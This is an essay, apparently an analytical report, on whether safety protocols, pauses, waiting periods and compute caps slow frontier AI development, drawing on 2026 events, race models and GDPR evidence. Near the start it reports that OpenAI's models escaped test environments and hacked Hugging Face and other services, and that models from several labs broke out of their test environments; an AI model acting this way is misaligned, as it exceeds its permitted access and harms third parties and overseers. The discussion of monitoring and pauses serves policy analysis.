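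Krishnan also wonders whether the ambitious 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance. Amodei says that many recruits at Anthropic said they had joined because of a particular responsible practice, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused in August, after several of its senior safety staff had already left. If a two-week pause keeps a few experienced people from leaving, that could make up for a good part of what the company loses by pausing.

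### Would earlier safeguards have avoided the pauses?

The strongest evidence that existing safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI. After testing the safeguards it already used in its public products, it said in retrospect that they would have prevented the incident. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous and left out some research runs in which models used tools. OpenAI could therefore have prevented the incident by extending existing safeguards to more of its own research.

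OpenAI made this judgement of its own safeguards in hindsight, and it concerns the incident, not every delay that followed. Astra would still have reached the Critical level in August, and OpenAI would still have had to meet its own rule. Better preparation could have shortened that delay, but OpenAI would probably still have needed time to check that the safeguards worked on a more capable model.

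Earlier monitoring would also have used computing power. Take again a company that spends half its computing on monitored inference and so loses about 9% of its capacity. Starting the monitoring 26 weeks earlier would have used about 2.4 weeks' worth of computing. A complete two-week halt would lose two weeks' worth, and OpenAI's halt was only partial. Judged by computing power alone, the company would have done slightly better to skip the earlier monitoring and accept the pause. The result changes if earlier monitoring would also have shortened the hold on the largest run, or if only a tenth of the computing needed monitoring, which would reduce the loss to about half a week's worth. It changes much more if you count the harm to Hugging Face and the other services that OpenAI's models hacked.

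The September incident happened after OpenAI had improved its monitoring. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier one but still stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and gave up the affected run. Faster detection may have limited the damage, but it did not prevent a pause, and with weaker monitoring OpenAI might have missed the incident and not paused at all.

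Counting pauses can be misleading because a company that monitors well notices more incidents and so may pause more often. Suppose two companies each have ten similar incidents, and each stops for a week whenever it notices one. The company with good monitoring notices nine and loses nine weeks, while the other notices two and loses two weeks. Monitoring would seem to slow development, although the second company has eight undiscovered problems that may delay it far more later.

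Comparing companies with and without protocols might correct for this, but all the leading companies have protocols. According to Johnson, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Perhaps the protocols did little to prevent such incidents, or perhaps there would have been many more without them. Comparing 2026 with earlier years doesn't help much, because the models became far better at finding ways around restrictions while the companies were tightening them.

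OpenAI could make a better comparison from its own records. Before July it monitored only some research workloads, so it could compare how often monitored and unmonitored workloads went wrong and how many days of work each kind lost. Because it monitored the riskiest workloads first, it would have to adjust for that difference in risk, or monitoring would look useless or even harmful. It would also need to publish how much computing stood idle during each pause, how much engineers moved to other work, and when each model would have been ready without the pauses.

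## What models of AI races and waiting periods predict

Researchers can add a safety rule to a mathematical model, keep everything else the same and work out what changes, which they can't do with real events such as the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers have modelled races between careful and careless developers. Others have forecast how fast AI will improve as AI systems take over more of the research, and how much a delay at one company would slow that progress.

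### A race in which safety is slower

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing to dominate some use of AI. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and reduce a developer's speed from *s* to 1. The two developers divide the market's income each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. But a developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

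The table shows each developer's average earnings per round if carelessness brings a 50% chance of disaster. The other assumptions come from a follow-up paper by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. A careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, which needs 100 rounds to finish. The prize is 10,000, the market brings in 4 a round, and precautions cost 1 a round.

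| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two careful developers each get half the prize (50 a round) and half the market income (2 a round), minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. A careless developer with a careful rival wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round. It also earns 2.4 a round from the market, but it has a 50% chance of losing all of this. A developer earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, but if both are careless, each earns 38.5 instead of 51.

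When the prize is much larger than the market income, this conflict arises if

*1 − 1/s < chance of disaster < 1 − 1/(3s)*

If careless developers finish 1.5 times as fast, that means a chance of disaster between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers earn more if both are careless, because the extra speed makes up for the occasional disaster. Above 78%, carelessness is so dangerous that careful development prevails without any rule.

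The 33% figure is based only on the developers' own earnings. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims have no stake in the race, so the public would want precautions at a much lower level of risk than the two developers would.

The model also can't show whether precautions slow development, because Han and colleagues assumed that they do. They reasoned that precautions take time and effort, so they set *s* above 1. If careful developers finished sooner because they had less work to redo, *s* would be below 1. The careful developer would then win the prize and wouldn't need a rule to make it take precautions.

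### Penalties, rewards and promises

In many repeated games, players learn to cooperate by copying each other's last move. Han and colleagues modeled a developer that starts out careful and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. This strategy didn't make the race any safer. The model therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards would by itself keep companies careful.

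Next, they let a careful developer punish a careless rival by slowing it down, at some cost to its own speed. In practice this could mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. When the punishment is severe enough to stop both developers, a careless developer gains nothing by racing against a punisher. If the prize is also large, careful development prevails across the whole range where there was a conflict. But developers also punish carelessness when the risk is low and both would earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

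A careful developer can reward a careful rival by lending it staff or sharing knowledge, which speeds up the rival and slows down the giver. Suppose two careful developers each move at a speed of 1 without help, and each one's help adds 0.5 to the other's speed and takes 0.2 off its own. If they help each other, both move at 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Han and colleagues found that in several scenarios, rewards made development faster while keeping it safe, and didn't cause over-regulation.

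This is the closest these race models come to showing that safety can speed up development, but the extra speed comes from the help, not the precautions. AI companies might get a similar benefit by sharing monitoring tools, though they would probably be less willing to lend engineers to a rival close behind them.

The 2021 paper adds voluntary promises. Before the race, each developer can offer to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both sign. Either the rival or an outside institution penalizes a developer that signs and then cheats, but not one that refuses to sign.

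Developers who are willing to sign take precautions only when their rival signs too. In the example above, a developer that refuses to sign therefore faces a rival that takes no precautions, and earns 38.5 a round. Signing and keeping the promise earns 51, minus any cost of making the agreement. Signing and then cheating would earn 76.2 without a penalty. In one of the paper's cases, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race.

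Han and colleagues found that these agreements made development much safer than punishment alone did in the range where there was a conflict. Where the risk was low, developers could still choose to move fast. A regulator also didn't have to know in advance how dangerous the technology was, which is an advantage in AI.

The result depends on someone noticing that a developer has broken its promise and imposing a large enough penalty. In the example, a developer gains about 50% more by cheating than by keeping its promise. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small next to what a company might earn by releasing a frontier model first. Developers in the model also can't rewrite their promises, which AI companies have done repeatedly.

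Han and colleagues also assume a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their executives try to anticipate one another. Still, the paper supports the fairly general point that a promise does more to keep a race safe if the company would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

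Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The first company invests in safety, the second invests further in safety, and they share the revenue.

An invented example based on the simplest version of their model shows how a rule can backfire. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 3 (half of the 8 in revenue, minus 1 in costs).

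Now a regulator requires the finished product to have at least 1.8 units of safety and makes only the app maker responsible. The model developer can stop investing in safety, because the app maker will have to provide all 1.8 units. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, while the app maker's falls to 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 2 units to 1.8.

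Suppose the regulator instead requires 1.2 units from the model developer and 2.4 in the finished product. Each company adds 1.2 units and earns 3.36, so the product is safer and both companies make more money than without a rule. Without the rule, neither company adds this much because it would pay the full cost of its extra effort and receive only half the revenue from it.

Laufer and colleagues found both effects in more complicated versions, where companies choose the product's performance as well as its safety. In one example, a weak rule that applied only to the three app makers lowered safety in two of the three products. They found that such a rule can backfire in a wide range of cases, provided the model developer would have invested in safety anyway and the app maker was making a profit.

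The second rule in the example fits the strong Porter hypothesis, since both regulated companies are better off. But Laufer and colleagues assume that safety brings in revenue, which is more plausible for reliability than for preventing misuse. Their model has no rival developers and no measure of time, so it can't show whether either rule would slow development. California's law applies to frontier developers, so the backfiring result is mainly a reason not to move that responsibility to the companies that build on their models.

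### How a wait becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models what happens as AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, and uses the model to estimate how much a pause or waiting period would delay later milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, applies the model to Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining and finds that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

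The effect is small because research continues during the pause, and a training run that starts in January should benefit from what staff have learned since November. The estimate covers only the pretraining pause, not the effect of moving staff to safety work.

Amodei described six weeks as a long delay relative to Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Such a delay could erase much of a company's lead in training new models while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Even a longer delay at one company may do little to slow the frontier if a close rival keeps going.

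A waiting period works differently because it applies to every new model. After training a model, the company has to wait before using it for research, and in the meantime its researchers use the previous one. The delay from each new model is roughly

*delay = wait × (1 − research speed with old model ÷ research speed with new model)*

Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the company always waits two months before using it. During the wait, its researchers work at half the speed they could have reached, so each wait delays them by one month. After three models the total delay is three months, which is longer than a single wait. If each new model made research only 10% faster, a two-month wait would delay them by about five and a half days per model. This calculation holds only if the company doesn't finish the next model before the wait is over.

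In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and got longer delays than Lifland, mostly because they measured to a later milestone.

| Milestone | Source | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
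| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delay grows with each milestone because the company has gone through more waits by then, and because slower research also delays new AI models. The two teams may also have set up their runs differently, which could explain part of the gap. Their results broadly agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because both teams used the same model.

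Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to avoid much of the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count.

### Computing power and who gives it up

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by about a year. That is far longer than any of the delays from waiting periods. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

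A simple formula helps explain the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45*

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a waiting period leaves researchers with a slightly older model and makes their labour 10% less productive, progress slows by about 6%. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities. Cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the pace of progress (0.234^0.45 ≈ 0.52).

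Researchers still disagree about how the two inputs compare in practice. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have given its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive, and puts AI's share below 50% after allowing for this. If Tadepalli is right, the case for limiting computing power is stronger. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Dean and Lifland (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) think that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

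Larsen and Dean point out that a safety measure slows development only if it takes inputs such as computing power or labour away from research, or makes research use them less efficiently. A company can therefore do more safety work without slowing its research if it takes the resources from another part of the business. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When the lab takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers' share, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

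Under Gan's main assumptions, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But in this model the lab's computing power is already committed, so losing customers doesn't leave it with fewer chips later.

Gan also tests what happens if the lab has to fix the shares before it knows how well safety research will work. With the fixed shares Gan tests, the lab loses little by committing early, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. This is encouraging for pre-committed protocols, at least for deciding how much to spend. The exception could matter a great deal, because work on making models reliable and controllable often also makes them more useful.

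### How much weight the forecasts can bear

A small change in assumptions can move these forecasts much further than a waiting period does. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model with a separate measure of how well AI systems can judge whether a gain on a test will carry over to real use. The variant predicts that AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 if that ability improves quickly, or in February 2029 if it improves slowly. This 20-month difference is four times the longest delay Lifland expects from a 90-day wait.

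A forecast can get the date wrong and still be roughly right about the delay, since the same error affects the versions with and without a wait. But the assumption that ronbodkin changed could also affect the delay. If new models help research less, each wait causes less delay, but the company may go through more waits before it reaches the milestone. The forecasts are more useful for comparing policies, such as one late training run and a wait for every model, than for predicting an exact number of days.

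Most of these forecasters want a much longer slowdown. Lifland's group thinks companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. It expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Larsen and Dean say that even the year gained from their cap would probably not be enough. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" he hopes for.

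People who want a long slowdown have a reason to stress how little a short one achieves, but that doesn't make their figures wrong. A company could use the same figures to argue that waiting would do it little harm. Lifland also calls the effect of a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and supports making waits longer.

The forecasts are less helpful for judging whether a wait could save more time than it loses. They estimate how much research progress a company loses by waiting to use a new model, but the company can also test the model during the wait. If a 14-day wait sets research back by seven days but uncovers a fault that would have halted training for 11 days, the company finishes four days sooner.

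## When compliance becomes an advantage, and for whom

A safety rule can slow a company down and still leave it better off, if it burdens the company's rivals more or wins customers they can't get. This might happen in four ways. Some compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a smaller share of a large company's budget. Customers may pay extra for a product they trust. A company that complies early may be ready when its rivals are forced to follow. And a rule that binds everyone can keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones.

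### Fixed costs and small rivals

A legal team, a set of written procedures and an annual report might cost $10 million whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $50 million one. Other costs grow with the work a company does. If a rule also requires monitoring that takes 5% of everything a company spends, the total burden is

*share of budget = fixed cost ÷ budget + 5%*

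This comes to 5.1% for the large company and 25% for the small one, and fixed costs account for the whole difference. The cost of OpenAI's new monitoring mostly grows with company size, so being larger does little to reduce the relative burden.

The large company still has to pay its $10 million, so it gains only if it picks up enough business from smaller rivals that leave the market. Suppose a rival with $100 million in yearly sales closes. If the large company wins half of those sales at a 30% profit margin, it earns $15 million and is $5 million ahead, but if it wins only a quarter, it is $2.5 million behind.

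This kind of advantage requires no innovation, and it works only against smaller companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all afford a legal team, so the fixed costs of compliance might protect them from newcomers but don't help any of them beat the other two.

### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best-studied example in the digital economy is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect and use the personal data of people in the EU, wherever they are based, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

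Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that more than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included ones people would have wanted. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

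According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google caused most of this. In December 2017 it announced that it would remove outdated apps, the first removal on that scale in its store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, where the same law applied, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters afterwards, and it had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

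The comparison with Apple is imperfect. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so Apple's store probably had fewer neglected apps that developers would withdraw when faced with a new expense. But Google's clear-out explains the sudden drop much better than the law does, and its stricter checks may also explain part of the fall in new apps. The figure of a third is therefore a poor estimate of the law's effect. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) nevertheless cites it as an example of the harm regulation can do.

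An October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues is harder to explain away. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true effect may be larger. But developers who removed one app may have kept several others, and these figures are far below a third of all apps.

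The law's effect on competition is clearer among companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018 as if from France and recorded which suppliers each site used. They also measured concentration, the degree to which a few large suppliers dominated.

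| | One week after the law | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration, all suppliers | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, especially Google and Facebook. About three-quarters of the decline in suppliers came within two days of the deadline, which makes causes other than the law unlikely.

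The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may also have realised they could safely go back to their old suppliers. The effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely. A large company's advantage from a rule may well fade if nobody enforces it.

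Critics of European regulation often go further and blame it for Europe's lack of large technology companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford disagrees. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that the United States leads because of deeper features of its economy and legal system. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) lists four problems that Bradford finds in Europe:

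- Its digital market is still divided by national differences in law, politics and culture.
- Start-ups depend on cautious banks because venture capital is scarce.
- Bankruptcy laws make failure expensive, and the culture discourages risk.
- Immigration rules make it hard to attract skilled foreigners.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Europe could catch up by repealing its rules. It doesn't show that the rules are harmless, and Bradford accepts that they sometimes hold back innovation. GDPR also binds American companies that serve Europeans, so comparing the European and American economies is a poor way to measure its effect.

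Bradford cites Apple as a company that benefited. It responded to GDPR by letting users stop apps from tracking them. Apple could still see the data that those apps lost, which helped it sell personalised advertising. Apple innovated in response to a rule and profited from it, as Porter would predict, but it could do so because it controlled the phone, and part of its gain came at the expense of the apps.

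### What AI laws cost, and who is exempt

Official estimates of the paperwork costs of AI laws are modest. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical "high-risk" AI system worth €170,000, such as software for sorting job applications, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply with the proposed AI Act, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, so this estimate is of little use for judging compliance costs for frontier AI.

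*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects estimates of compliance time and cost. California's economists estimated that each business would spend 120 hours, at a cost of $6,768, assessing the risks of its data processing in the first year. They expected programmers to spend 240 to 360 hours complying with new rules on automated decisions, at a cost of up to $32,810. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for the most advanced models would have taken 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each.

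Rinehart thinks these numbers are too low. A business that hired outside consultants for the risk assessment would pay $17,760 instead of $6,768, and industry groups told the government that 5,000 hours was a serious underestimate. But such estimates can also be too high. Federal auditors who reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018 found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

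Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their guesses for the reporting rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These guesses aren't evidence of what companies would spend. But even 1,140 hours, at the $100.61 an hour that California allowed for lawyers, would cost only about $115,000, or 0.2% of a $50 million budget, so reporting alone would hardly drive anyone out of frontier AI.

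Delay can cost a large company far more. Martin Cid Magazine reported that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, or about $840 million a week. If holding back a model cut sales by 5% for six weeks, the company would lose about $250 million in revenue.

Lawmakers also try to spare small developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's S.B. 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Training at the higher threshold cost about $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. S.B. 53 reserves its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

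A revenue threshold limits how badly fixed costs can hurt a small company. With a $500 million threshold, a fixed cost of $10 million is at most 2% of revenue for any company that has to pay it, and the company with a $50 million budget would most likely be exempt. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would also be exempt, even if it trained a very dangerous model.

Thresholds based on computing power have the opposite problem, because computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $12.5 million in 2029, and the rule would start to cover much smaller companies. S.B. 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a newer idea of counting everything a company spends on AI research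 or computing. This would cover a rich laboratory without revenue and leave out a small company that trains one large model cheaply.

### Do customers and investors pay for caution?

Customers who say in surveys that they want safe AI may still buy the model that writes the best code. Measuring how much they value safety requires comparing products that differ in little else. For example, an insurer might charge less to cover a business that uses an independently tested model, or a buyer might choose between two similar models when only one has a safety certificate.

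Anthropic's sales are a poor test of whether compliance is an advantage because the company has changed so much else. Its expected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was more than double the first quarter's $4.8 billion. But Martin Cid Magazine credits much of this growth to businesses and developers who use its programming tools, and to the model's skill at writing and reviewing code. Some of these customers may also trust Anthropic more than its rivals, but the revenue figures can't show how many.

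A safety protocol evidently doesn't prevent a company from raising enormous sums. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it published its first protocol in 2023, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and at $965 billion in its most recent funding round, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth without a protocol, and it has since dropped its promise to pause.

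Morningstar's analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit what it can earn from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. These are opinions about what investors might do, without data on what they have paid.

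The websites in the GDPR study provide better evidence about real purchases. When the law made their owners responsible for how suppliers handled data, the owners favoured large suppliers, possibly because these seemed less legally risky. Their use of suppliers that help with privacy compliance more than doubled. The law gave them a reason to pay for privacy, even if they cared no more about it than before.

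The same reasoning suggests that AI customers would pay for assurance if they had to cover the cost of any harm themselves. Suppose a business uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million in damage. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $25,000 a year to the business if it would have to pay for the damage, and almost nothing if someone else would. A law that made customers liable for harm from the AI they use could therefore increase a careful developer's sales.

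### The customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in 2026 because of limits it had set in advance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on February 26.

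On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation unlawful. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after supposedly concluding that the company was a saboteur (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law (ABC News, September 25). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

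Even a complete victory in court might not bring the business back. Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of the revenue it expected in the second quarter of 2026. The decision also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so the full cost is larger. A smaller company with the same contract might not have survived losing it.

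The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, not about the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety protocol, so it is only indirect evidence of the burden those thresholds impose. It does show how much the value of a written commitment depends on the buyer. A bank might be reassured by an AI supplier that refuses some kinds of work, but the Pentagon wanted to make those decisions itself and could turn to other suppliers. If the law had barred every AI company from selling for these two purposes, Anthropic's refusal would not have set it apart from its competitors.

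### Complying before rivals have to

Porter expected companies that face a rule early to profit when their rivals have to catch up. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) describes a case where this seems to have happened. During the 1980s, Nokia and Ericsson helped develop GSM, a European standard for mobile phones. The EU then made GSM compulsory, while the United States let several standards compete. In the 1990s, Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment. Meyers and de Streel add that many people credit carbon prices for Europe's lead in green technologies.

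GDPR did not create the thriving privacy technology industry that European lawmakers had hoped for, although other countries copied many of its rules. Meyers and de Streel conclude that European companies gained mainly where strict rules rewarded something they were already good at.

GSM is also an unusually favourable case. A phone becomes more useful when other networks follow the same standard, so the rule enlarged the market for everyone who made GSM equipment. Customers get no comparable benefit when a second AI company adopts the same test for biological risks.

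An early start on safety protocols is also easy to copy. Anthropic had more than two years to practise with its protocol before California required one, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also written theirs well before the requirement. A filter that adds only 1% to computing costs would be harder to copy, as would a secure training system that takes engineers months to build. If early compliance gives any AI company an advantage, it probably comes from this kind of engineering.

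Whether to start early depends on how likely the rule is. Suppose early compliance costs $20 million a year for two years. If a law then requires the same safeguards, rivals need three months to catch up, which is worth $100 million to the company that is ready. The expected gain in millions is

*chance of the law × 100 − 40*

The company should start preparing early if it thinks the chance of regulation is above 40%. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI rules. That would have lowered the chance of regulation in the states, and so reduced the reward for preparing.

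### Common rules and the charge of regulatory capture

In the race models of the previous section, a careful developer loses to a careless one unless something binds them both. Anthropic made the same argument when it gave up its promise to pause. It replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which Tech Trenches describes as goals that the company publishes and grades itself against.

A common rule reduces the cost of caution without removing it. Suppose a company that delays a model on its own spends $100 million on safety work and loses another $200 million in sales to rivals. If all its rivals have to delay too, the delay costs it only the $100 million. If the rule doesn't cover some rivals, perhaps because they are in another country, and they take a quarter of those sales, the delay costs it $150 million. A common rule can therefore be good for every company it binds, because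 each keeps its place in the market, and still slow down frontier AI.

Critics accuse AI companies that ask for such rules of wanting to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when the rules serve established companies instead of the public. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller firms, as S.B. 53 does, and that it had no reason to harm start-ups because they are among its most important customers.

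The exemption works well for start-ups, but it doesn't help a company that has just outgrown the threshold, or one that would have to redesign its products around practices Anthropic already follows. An established company can also benefit from a rule simply because the rule was modeled on its own procedures. But a company with mixed motives can still be right about the danger, and the rule may still be worth having.

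One useful test of a company's good faith is whether it asks for a rule that would constrain it more than its current practice does. Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators inside the labs and a wait of 60 to 90 days seem to pass, since Anthropic had committed only to a 14-day experiment. But requiring every leading company to wait could also protect a leader from being overtaken, so passing the test doesn't prove good faith.

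Companies can also use deregulation to protect themselves from competition. Meyers and de Streel warn that some firms may use the current worry about European competitiveness to get rid of rules that help new companies compete. They advise being especially suspicious when large, established firms want to remove a rule and smaller, younger ones want to keep it. The warning is more striking because the study's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, both large, established firms.

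### When AI does the compliance work

O'Keefe, who generally favours more AI regulation, and Frazier, who generally favours less, both argue that AI will make many compliance tasks cheap. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, track changes in the law, write reports and answer regulators' questions. In 2026, OpenAI was already using automated investigators to check suspicious activity by its models.

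Cheaper compliance would mostly help small companies. If AI did 80% of the work behind the $10 million fixed cost, the remaining $2 million would be 4% of a $50 million budget, down from 20%. The large company's share would fall only from 0.1% to 0.02%. A company that had complied early would also lose some of its lead, because latecomers could buy a tool that did what its staff had spent years learning to do.

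Other compliance burdens would remain. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that an AI agent can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a fixed waiting period. These are some of the largest burdens at the frontier. A 60-day wait, for example, may set a developer back further as models improve faster.

They propose that lawmakers write "automatability triggers" into some laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. In their example, a law would penalise people who export the weights of certain models that make it much easier for a beginner to create a dangerous pathogen. The law would start one month after the government found an automated test that

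1. wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models,
2. misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones,
3. costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms, and
4. produces a summary that people can easily check.

A test this accurate could still give many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If 10 in every 1,000 models were dangerous, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so about half of its alarms would be false. The human-readable summary therefore matters, and some expert work would remain.

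With the trigger, companies know what condition will start the rule, but not when. Software companies also have a reason to build the test, because they know that a market for it will follow. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger may arrive before the test does. In that case, people would be exporting the models the law was meant to stop, because the rule would not take effect until there was a cheap way to comply. They also warn that someone could misuse the test to train a model to be better at designing pathogens.

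A trigger therefore makes the most sense where a few years without the rule would do limited harm, as with routine reports and audits. Where the harm could be irreversible, lawmakers could start with the largest companies, which can afford to comply by hand, and extend the rule to smaller ones when the tools are ready. This would avoid most of the burden on small firms without leaving the most capable models uncovered.

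### Who gains, and under what conditions

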